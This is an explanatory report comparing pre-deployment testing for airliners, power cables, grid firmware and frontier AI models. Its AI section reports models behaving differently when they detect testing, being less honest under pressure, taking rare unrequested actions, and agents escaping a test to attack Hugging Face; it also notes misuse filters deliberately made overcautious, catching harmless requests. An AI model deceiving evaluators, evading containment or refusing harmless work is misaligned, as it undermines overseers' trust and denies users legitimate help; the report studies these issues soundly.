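Even at that pace, 120,000 cycles take about two years. The US rule, in the text on omb.report, lets the FAA issue a type certificate before the test ends if it has approved a plan for finishing. Until the test ends, no aircraft in service may make more flights than half the number of cycles the test airframe has completed. By July 2026 the 777-9 rig had passed 63,000 cycles, which would allow each aircraft 31,500 flights, or 45 years at the average rate. At the same pace, the test would end around July 2027, the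 year in which Boeing plans its first delivery.

Boeing's earlier tests also continued after airlines had begun flying the aircraft. Those on the original 777 ended in March 1997, almost two years after it entered service (Boeing, 1997), and those on the 787 ended in September 2015, about four years after. Passengers took little extra risk, because the test airframe had always been through far more simulated flights than any aircraft in the fleet had flown. Patients who take a drug under accelerated approval don't have a similar safety margin.

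### What delayed the 777X

The original 777 received its certificate ten months after its first flight. The 777-9 first flew in January 2020, and the FAA did not authorize the first certification flight tests until July 2024.

| Delay announced | Change | Main reasons | Did testing find a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First flight moved to 2020, first delivery from 2020 to 2021 | Engine parts less durable than expected | Yes |
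| July 2020 | First delivery moved to 2022 | Pandemic; certification expected to take longer | No |
| January 2021 | To late 2023 | Weak demand; regulators wanted more evidence and design changes | Mostly no |
| April 2022 | To 2025 | Certification work underestimated; an uncommanded pitch movement in a 2020 test flight | Partly |
| October 2024 | To 2026 | Broken and cracked engine mounting parts; a strike | Partly |
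| October 2025 | To 2027 | Slower FAA authorizations | No |
| 2026 | Some tests may move to 2027 | An engine seal less durable than expected | Yes |

By a rough count, faults found in testing explain one of the seven years of delay and partly explain about three more. The other three years had other causes. Aviation Week's *Boeing 777X Launches Flight Test Campaign* attributes the late first flight to durability problems with the new engine, General Electric's GE9X. In AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge*, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the 2025 delay on slower FAA authorizations and said that technical problems were not the cause.

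That account is Boeing's. The FAA withholds authorization when it considers the evidence incomplete, so a slow approval may be due to a slow regulator, an unready company or both. In 2021, the agency refused to authorize certification flights and complained that Boeing's design data were immature.

The 777X's certification flights have five main phases. The FAA approved the third in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025). By July 2026 it had approved both parts of the fourth, and half of the planned certification testing was complete. The fifth phase remained, along with tests for routes that take a twin-engine aircraft far from any airport. *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says* (Vasile, 2026) reports that these long-range tests were waiting for a plan to certify the engine seal. In November,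 Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicted another delay.

### Changing an aircraft that already has a certificate

A manufacturer that alters a certified aircraft repeats only part of this work. Under eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. The manufacturer's delegated engineers can often approve a minor change. A major change needs an amended type certificate, or a supplemental one if another company makes the change. The applicant must supply new evidence for everything it changed or affected, but the rest of the aircraft can often keep its original rules and evidence. The FAA requires a new type certificate only when it would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

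Manufacturers therefore have good reason to keep updating old designs. The 737-7, a new version of the 737 MAX, belongs to a family that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing test-flew it for only 686 hours. The larger 737-10 took more than 2,000. By September 2026 Boeing had finished the 737-10's flight tests but still had to submit documents to the FAA, a stage at which, Ortberg said, "all the real work is done". But the legal category doesn't reliably show how much work is involved. The 777-9 has new wings and engines, yet it falls under an amendment to the original 777's certificate.

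Redesigning and certifying even one part can take most of a year. The FAA certified the GE9X engine in 2020, but in February 2026 GE disclosed a possible durability problem with the mid-seal, which connects the engine's front and rear sections. According to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*, GE had identified the cause by April and began shipping engines with a new seal in the third quarter. In September, GE still expected FAA certification of the part to take a few more months. GE says Boeing can use the old seal for the certification work already under way.

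## What must new equipment pass before a power grid relies on it?

No agency certifies power cables the way the FAA certifies airliners. In Europe, a company can sell a new high-voltage cable without a type certificate. It will still spend about a year ageing a length of the cable at a test site, because grid operators, the companies that run transmission lines, won't buy it otherwise. This custom is strong because a fault in an undersea cable can take months to repair.

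### Who asks for which test

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for the tests, and CIGRE, an association of grid engineers, publishes recommendations that the IEC often adopts later. According to the foreword of IEC's *Power cables with extruded insulation and their accessories* (2022), IEC standards are themselves only recommendations, and the IEC certifies no products. A grid operator makes the tests binding by writing them into its contracts, often with additions. The Danish operator Energinet, for example, set up a *Supplier qualification system for 525 kV HVDC power cables and installation*, which it has since closed for lack of projects. Energinet set it up under an EU directive that regulates how utilities choose suppliers but lets them decide which tests to require.

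Legal requirements matter more where equipment connects to the grid. An EU network code specifies how a high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) link must behave when the grid's voltage or frequency is disturbed. The EU's agency for energy regulators, ACER (2024), has proposed updating the code for offshore networks and storage. The owner of a new link first runs it under interim permission, normally for up to 24 months, while completing the tests for final permission.

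Mazzanti (2025), in *HVDC Cable System Testing*, reviews the tests for DC cables with plastic insulation. With pilot operation added, the sequence looks like this:

| Stage | What engineers test | Time | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type test | A short loop of the new design, with its joints | 30 days of heating and raised voltage | The buyer, following IEC or CIGRE |
| Prequalification | About 100 m of cable with all its accessories | 360 days | The buyer, following IEC or CIGRE |
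| Routine tests | Every length that leaves the factory | One to two hours at raised voltage | The buyer, following IEC or CIGRE |
| Commissioning | The cable after laying | An hour at raised voltage | The buyer |
| Pilot operation | The whole link, carrying power | Weeks to two years | The buyer and, in the EU, the network code |

Schulze, Verhoeven and Vercellotti report in *Experience Type Testing HVAC/HVDC Cables & On-Site Commissioning Tests of AC Cables* that about a quarter of grid components initially fail type tests, and that cables and their accessories fail more often. The failure rate has not fallen in 25 years. All three authors work for KEMA Labs, which sells such tests and sees only what manufacturers send it. Established firms could also have improved while new manufacturers and more ambitious designs kept the overall rate up.

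India's Central Electricity Authority warns in its *Guidelines for the Type Tests for Major Equipment in Power Sector* that equipment that passes a type test can still fail in service, because the stresses of real use may not match those in the laboratory. Workmanship and materials may also get worse over the years while the design stays the same. Indian utilities therefore demanded repeat tests, sometimes so often that manufacturers complained, and for some products testing took longer than manufacturing. The Authority now recommends accepting a type test for ten years for transmission cables, seven for relays and three for smart meters in the distribution network, provided the manufacturer makes no major change.

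Commissioning tests check for damage from transport, laying and jointing, which factory tests cannot find. The IEC advises against using DC voltage to test the main insulation of AC cables, because the test is ineffective and may itself cause damage.

Pilot operation is the least standardised stage. The modern type of HVDC converter first carried power in 1997, on a 10 km trial line in Sweden rated at 3 megawatts. A commercial link to the island of Gotland followed in 1999, with plastic-insulated cable at 80 kilovolts (kV). By 2019 such cables had reached 400 kV, on the Nemo Link between Britain and Belgium, and operators have since ordered them at 525 kV. Each step gave engineers some field experience before the next, but never decades of it, so they rely on the prequalification test to assess long-term performance.

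### A year that stands for forty

The IEC introduced prequalification in 2001 for AC cables above 150 kV. The grid relies heavily on these cables, and they operate closer to the limits of their insulation than lower-voltage cables do. Their insulation is also thicker, so heating and cooling strain it more.

*How to perform a prequalification test* (Pultrum, Sloot and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Engineers install about 100 metres of cable with at least one of each kind of joint and termination, burying some of it and fixing some in a tunnel or duct. They hold it at 1.7 times its rated voltage for a year. During that year they heat the conductor slightly above its highest operating temperature for at least 8 hours, let it cool for at least 16, and repeat this at least 180 times. Then they apply artificial lightning pulses and examine the cable for damage. The standard leaves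 some choices to the laboratory, and Pultrum and colleagues warn that these can affect the outcome.

The heating cycles imitate the daily rise and fall of demand. Metal and plastic expand by different amounts as they warm, which strains the surfaces where they meet, especially in joints. The voltage stresses the insulation at weak spots such as tiny voids and specks of dirt. A branching channel of damage, called an electrical tree, can grow from a weak spot until the insulation fails.

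The DC version runs at 1.45 times rated voltage for 360 days: 160 with a daily heating cycle, 80 with constant heating and 120 with no heating. The unheated period matters because temperature changes where in the insulation a DC field is strongest.

To convert test time into service time, engineers assume that the life *t* of the insulation falls as a power of the voltage *U*:

*U*ⁿ × *t* = constant

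A year at *K* times rated voltage then counts as *K*ⁿ years of service. Mazzanti (2026) points out in *A New Approach to the Inverse Power Model* that the IEC's test for AC cables implies an exponent *n* of 7, so a year at 1.7 times rated voltage counts as 1.7⁷, or about 41, years. CIGRE uses an exponent of 10 for DC cables, so a year at 1.45 times rated voltage also counts as about 41 years. About a year of either test therefore represents a design life of 40 years.

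The result is very sensitive to the test voltage and the exponent. At 1.40 times rated voltage instead of 1.45, the 360 days would represent only 29 years of service. At 1.45 times with an exponent of 7 instead of 10, they would represent 13 years. More than twenty years ago, CIGRE chose 10 as a cautious lower limit, and some newer plastics have exponents as high as 26. With an exponent of 26, one test would represent more than 15,000 years, which is unrealistic because something other than voltage would destroy the cable long before then.

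By the same formula, the DC type test, which runs for 30 days at 1.85 times rated voltage, is already equivalent to 39 years at rated voltage. Engineers still run the longer test because they don't fully trust the formula. The further the test voltage is from the rated one, the less the test resembles service. Mazzanti describes the durations as a compromise between staying near the rated voltage and finishing in an acceptable time.

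Heating cycles are harder to speed up, since a thick cable needs most of a day to warm up and cool down. Forty years of daily peaks would put a cable through about 14,600 cycles, and the AC test may include only 180, or about 1%. That percentage somewhat understates how demanding the test is, because each test cycle reaches the full design temperature and many days in service would not. Still, no cable test comes close to Boeing's fatigue rig, which simulates more than three lifetimes of flights.

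### Ageing by heat

Engineers can also age materials faster by heating them, because the chemical reactions that make plastic brittle speed up with temperature. The Arrhenius relation estimates by how much:

acceleration = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ is the service temperature and *T*₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvin. The activation energy *E* is the minimum energy molecules need to react, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

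Suppose a cable's insulation runs at 60 °C, engineers test pieces of it at 90 °C, and the activation energy is 1.0 electronvolt. The insulation then ages about 18 times faster in the test, so 27 months in the oven represent 40 years of service. If the true activation energy were 0.8 electronvolts, the insulation would age only 10 times faster, and the same 27 months would represent 22 years.

The extrapolation holds only if the same reaction, with the same activation energy, causes the failure at both the test and service temperatures, which limits how hot the oven can be. At 130 °C the formula gives an acceleration of about 420, which would fit 40 years into five weeks. But the crystals in polyethylene, the usual insulation, melt at around 110 °C, so the test would age a material with a different structure from the one in the ground.

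Heat contributes little to the accelerated aging in a prequalification test, because the conductor gets only slightly hotter than it could in service. Mazzanti estimates a cable's life under such a test by combining the voltage and Arrhenius formulas. He adds up the fraction of life used in each part of a heating cycle and assumes that the most stressed point in the insulation limits the life of the whole cable.

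These formulas don't account for causes of failure that the test leaves out. Early plastic-insulated cables developed water trees, which are fine channels that grow where moisture and an electric field act together. Manufacturers changed their materials and tests in response. Mazzanti warns that nobody yet knows from field experience how well plastic-insulated DC cables keep water out in the deep sea, where operators already plan to lay them. He also finds it "really puzzling" that CIGRE's qualification tests don't measure the electric charge that gets trapped in DC insulation and distorts the field. Laboratories can measure this charge on full-size cables.

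Test loops are also short, at about 100 metres, while some links exceed 100 kilometres. If one 100-metre stretch in a thousand contained a defect that would cause a failure within 40 years, a test loop would almost certainly pass. A 100-kilometre link, however, would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one such defect. Routine tests on every length should catch some of these defects, but an hour at high voltage cannot reveal everything that a year would.

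### One test for several buyers

Buyers set their own requirements, so a manufacturer may have to repeat a long test because two contracts differ slightly. ENTSO-E's *Roadmap Towards Future-Proof Grids* (2025), which Europe's association of transmission operators wrote with manufacturers and local network companies, acknowledges that departures from IEC and CIGRE tests might lengthen projects. Nine operators then compared their requirements for 525 kV DC cables. They had agreed on 15 of 21 prequalification items, up from 4 at the start, but only 24 of 63 type-test items, according to the resulting draft framework (ENTSO-E, 2026). *Towards a coordinated HV cable approach* (Bele, Bondo and colleagues, 2026), by engineers from six operators, describes a separate joint effort to align cable requirements.

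The draft would let manufacturers reuse some prequalification tests they have already run, even if those tests fall short of the new requirements. Operators would want future tests to include an electrical check of an underground cable's outer sheath, but they may accept older tests without one. They also would not insist that the components in an older test had been factory-tested first. One operator also wants measurements of trapped charge, but could accept earlier tests that lack them.

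A second document, ENTSO-E's *Range of Approval for HVDC Cable System*, lists which test results remain valid after a design change. If the conductor's cross-section grows by up to 20%, the manufacturer repeats only the electrical part of the type test. Insulating plastic from a different plant counts as a new material and needs four kinds of test, as does plastic with any change to its recipe.

Nearly all of the time saved would come from less repetition. The operators kept the 360-day minimum, and new tests would become stricter in some ways. For example, manufacturers would have to bend a cable before ageing it, a step that CIGRE leaves optional. ENTSO-E also objects to the shorter, 82-day test that CIGRE introduced in 2021 for modified versions of a qualified cable. It thinks the test includes too few heating cycles. Operators would settle for slightly less evidence mainly when accepting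 older tests.

It is unclear how much time this would save, and ENTSO-E gives no estimate. ENTSO-E's *Public Consultation on the Assessment Framework for Pre-Qualification and Testing*, which opened in May 2026, describes the framework as voluntary. Avoiding one repeat test saves a manufacturer about a year of testing, but a link opens sooner only if it would otherwise have had to wait for that cable. Links often don't have to wait, because a manufacturer can qualify a cable before winning an order for it. Several manufacturers, including Hellenic Cables, now have a 525 kV design ready or nearly ready. Offshore Energy's *Hellenic Cables earns qualification for 525 kV HVDC XLPE cable systems* reports that the company has qualified versions for land and sea.

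### Relays, inverters and their firmware

A protection relay may behave differently after an afternoon's work on its firmware, the built-in software, whereas a cable changes little after installation except by ageing. The relay measures current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open within a fraction of a second of a fault. Modern relays are small computers that stay in service for 15 years or more, and manufacturers revise their firmware many times over that period. Firmware also determines how inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, react when the grid is disturbed.

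The law regulates inverters more than cables. EU rules specify how generators must respond to changes in voltage and frequency, and many US states require inverters to carry a certificate from an independent laboratory. The certificate covers the inverter with the firmware the laboratory tested. Buyers decide most of the tests for relays, as they do for cables.

It isn't always obvious when an update requires new tests. Under the Central Electricity Authority's guidelines, a manufacturer must repeat type tests if it changes the technology or basic design, but not after minor changes that don't affect function or reliability. Many updates fall between a corrected spelling on a relay's display, which is clearly minor, and a new method of recognising faults, which clearly isn't. The manufacturer usually knows far better than the utility what has changed.

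Engineers test a relay's software by connecting the relay to a simulated grid and running thousands of faults on it, which may take days. Accelerated ageing doesn't help, because heating a relay won't reveal software errors any sooner. Simulation can give good evidence about the faults it includes, but an update that passes may still fail in a situation nobody included. The same is true of AI tools in control rooms.

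Waiting has risks too, since old firmware may contain a security hole known to attackers. US reliability rules require operators of important grid equipment to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, then apply the relevant ones or plan another protection within 35 more. Each 35-day period is a tenth of the time a cable spends in prequalification. In the EU, ENTSO-E's *Open Consultations* page for autumn 2026 included draft recommendations under a network code on cybersecurity for buying intelligent electronic devices, which include relays.

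Utilities can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few relays first. Many also protect an important line with two relays from different manufacturers, so that one firmware error is unlikely to disable both. Rooftop solar inverters rarely have such a backup, and their manufacturer can often update them all remotely, so a mistake in an update could spread quickly. In 2015, for example, the manufacturer Enphase changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in a single day. The update was meant to keep them from disconnecting during grid disturbances, because inverters with the same settings can all disconnect at once.

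## How often are frontier AI models released, and how long are they tested first?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each replaced their best public model about every ten weeks since early 2025. At that pace, a company would release about five models during one 360-day cable test, and about fifty in the ten years a typical drug takes from first human trial to approval.

### The release cycle

The table lists flagships, meaning each company's most capable general-purpose model available to the public at the time. It leaves out cheaper models, specialised models and models that only selected customers could use.

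| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (mid-year), GPT-6 Astra (early September), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | About 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 10 weeks |
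| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), Gemini 4 (later in the year) | About 24 weeks, up to February 2026 |

Google's figure is weak because it is the midpoint of only two intervals, 34 weeks and 13 weeks. The other medians depend somewhat on which models count as flagships. Counting GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, would lower OpenAI's median to about eight weeks. Anthropic's shortest interval, the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, is a little misleading because Fable 5 began a new, more expensive line and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale beside it.

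Some of these releases are modest upgrades. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that is faster, cheaper and better at coding than the one before. But even a small upgrade can change a model's behavior in ways that matter to anyone who built a product on the old one.

A company that releases a model every ten weeks can still test each one for longer than that, because it can test one model while it trains the next. But each model is the newest one in public use for only ten weeks, which limits how much anyone can learn from that use before the successor arrives.

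### What testers can learn in days

Developers usually publish their test results in a long document called a system card. Much of it covers capability tests, which measure how much harm a model could do or help someone do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies set capability thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards before release.

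Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a cheaper relative of the Fable models, on five sets of hacking tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but well behind Anthropic's strongest model at exploiting the flaws it found. Testers can run such tasks on many copies of a model at once and get scores within days.

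A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may have the skill while the testers haven't yet found the instructions or tools that bring it out. Some questions, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, also need human volunteers, whose work the company can't speed up. Even complete results can leave the answer in doubt. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

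Misuse tests check a model's safeguards. Fable 5 has automatic filters that detect risky questions, such as those about hacking, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company made the filters overcautious to release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the requests they catch are harmless. A team can learn in a few days whether known tricks get past the filters and how often ordinary users would trigger them, but not what millions of people will try over the following months.

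Behavioural tests look for things the model does that nobody asked for, such as lying or evading oversight. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also found some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, all apparently aimed at finishing the user's task. A thousand test conversations would have at most about a one in ten chance of including an action that rare. Monitoring large amounts of real use inside the company is a better way to find such actions, and it can cover many outputs quickly.

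Extra testing time helps less if the model behaves differently during tests. Unlike an electricity meter, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how much to discount a good result.

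Outside evaluators can check a developer's conclusions as far as their access allows. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 using the same kind of interface that customers use and some information from Anthropic. It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

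Nearly all of this testing is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. Validation should show whether a model does its job, but this testing can't, because a general-purpose model has no single job. A hospital that builds one into a triage tool learns very little from the system card about whether the tool will miss a heart attack.

### Reports of shorter testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They sometimes had less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI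 cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

One person told the Financial Times that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central. The Financial Times (2023) had earlier reported that one tester, the chemist Andrew White, used GPT-4 to propose a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a company that could make the compound. OpenAI used the testers' findings to block such answers before the general release.

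The two-month delay is the best evidence in these reports that a few days of testing is not enough. Unlike a capacitor, which shows no fault until it has aged, GPT-4 had its capabilities from the first day, and the testers needed time to find them. More testers or better automated tests might have found them sooner.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI defended its shorter tests by pointing to efficiency gains from automation. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI did not dispute in either response that its tests had become shorter.

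Automation doesn't resolve all of the criticism. OpenAI had promised to retrain copies of its models for specific misuse, such as biological weapons work, to see how dangerous they could become. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. A former employee objected that the company tested unfinished versions and then released different ones. OpenAI said the tested versions were nearly identical to the final ones.

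Anonymous sources are a limited basis for judging a whole company, and satisfied testers had less reason to talk to a reporter. Still, testers from across the industry made similar complaints to Axios a year later, in July 2026. They said they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that testers often share one usage-capped connection to the model, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. The article includes no reply from the companies about the shorter testing periods.

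The cost of testing and evaluators' dependence on companies for access make the problem worse. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary, and he thought this was partly why the testing windows were short.

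Other evidence suggests that testing windows are not always so short. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, 47 days before the release, although METR had tested an early version. A developer may also have tested a model for weeks before giving outside testers access, and the complaints to Axios don't show how long that internal testing lasts.

### When companies chose to wait

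On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of organisations, so they could fix their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, soon patched 271 flaws the model had helped it find.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards, 63 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to a general release. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of its best model, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. But 63 days is shorter than its median interval between flagships, so the staged rollout barely disturbed the release cycle.

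More delays followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models, according to Fortune (2026). By early September it was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Anthropic also announced temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

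By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to favour slowing the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January.

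Six weeks is more than half of one release cycle. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

The delay also comes before the next model exists, so it doesn't lengthen the testing of a finished one. Other steps do more to lengthen that testing. Rojas reports that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and that it limited internal use of one frontier model pending more tests. The company will also wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

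The 14-day wait addresses the risk that a model does harm before its public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so testing it just before public release would be too late. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests. But unless testing has become several times more efficient since GPT-4, it is too short to find capabilities like those that took two months to surface in that model.

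### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to test their most capable general-purpose models by attacking them to look for weaknesses, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

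A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. According to the wording METR quotes, companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Because signing is voluntary, the Code does not impose a legal minimum testing period, and neither does the Act.

In the United States, no federal law requires a company to test a model before releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks mandatory. The White House has since backed an accord that, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), encourages AI companies to bring in outside evaluators and give them employee-like access.

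California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets each company decide how long to test. If a company wrote a 60-day minimum into its framework, California could enforce that minimum, but the company could later revise the framework.

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor any American law sets a minimum number of days for testing a general-purpose model before release. Amodei has proposed a related legal requirement that companies wait more than 60 days before using a new model in capabilities research. That is over four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted for itself.

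## How do regulators approve products whose AI keeps changing?

A company that builds a medical device on a frontier AI model may see that model replaced before it finishes testing the device. Regulators approve a product based on evidence about one version, and an update can make that evidence out of date. Updates are harder to manage with a trained model than with ordinary software. An engineer who corrects one line of a program can usually work out which functions the line affects and retest those. Retraining changes many of a model's internal numbers at once, so a new version that does better on average may still fail on cases that the old one got right.

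Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared its first and second versions on the same 300 patients. The two versions agreed on 290 of them. The published percentages imply that the new version was correct on eight of the other ten, and the old version on two. The update was more accurate overall, but it would have turned two correct answers into wrong ones.

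Regulators handle updates in three main ways:

| Approach | What happens before an update reaches users | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | The maker gathers new evidence and the regulator reviews it | Most medical AI; the draft standard for aircraft |
| Approve a plan of changes | The maker runs tests that the regulator agreed to in advance | A few US medical devices |
| Update, and recall if necessary | The maker decides for itself | US robotaxis |

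### Freezing the model

Medical AI models usually stay fixed after approval. The FDA generally requires a new submission for changes to a device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, reports that over 1,500 devices that use machine learning had FDA authorization by June 2026, and that makers generally lock the model once they have it. In Europe, an update may also require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

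Aviation is stricter still. Its software standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to trace code to requirements, which they can't do for a neural network. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a machine learning standard to fill the gap, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The first issue of the draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) would cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The model would have to finish learning before it enters service. This would rule out online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself in use. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, would have to wait for a second issue.

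The draft also limits how much can depend on the model. Applicants could use the standard for software up to level C, where a failure might injure people but should not destroy the aircraft. A model that reads runway signs might qualify, but applicants could not use the standard for functions that the safety analysis puts at level A or B, such as flying the aircraft. A deployed model counts as software that is either qualified or not, so a retrained model would presumably need new evidence. How much it would need is unsettled. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, says researchers are still developing methods for certifying retrained models.

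The standard, ED-324, was still unpublished in early December 2026. The committee had hoped to publish it in June, after working through about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. In the seven years since the committee began, OpenAI has gone from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA, the European regulator, is moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

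There may be a way past the level C limit for some narrow problems. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work on collision avoidance, where a table gives the right advice for each combination of positions and speeds but is too large for the memory of current avionics. They train a small network to reproduce the table, run every entry through the network, and store the network's mistakes in a second, much smaller table that overrides it. In their best designs, the network alone gets at least 97% of entries right, and the combination gets all of them right.

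This would also make updates fairly easy, because a retrained network would need only a new list of mistakes, which a computer can compile. But the method depends on an existing table of correct answers, and none exists for camera images of runways. The guarantee also covers only the points in the table, not the values between them. Christensen and colleagues tested simplified versions of the real systems.

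Aviation has a separate rule for software tools that help engineers build or check an aircraft's code. Zietsman explains that a tool stays qualified as long as neither it nor its operating conditions change. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyse what the change affects and qualify those parts again. A company that relied on an AI model to check code would have to do this every time it switched to a newer model, unless engineers verified the model's output themselves.

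### When the hospital changes

The original evidence for a frozen model can be weak, and it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Epic's sepsis tool had both problems. Epic built it on records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In the company's own tests, the tool scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

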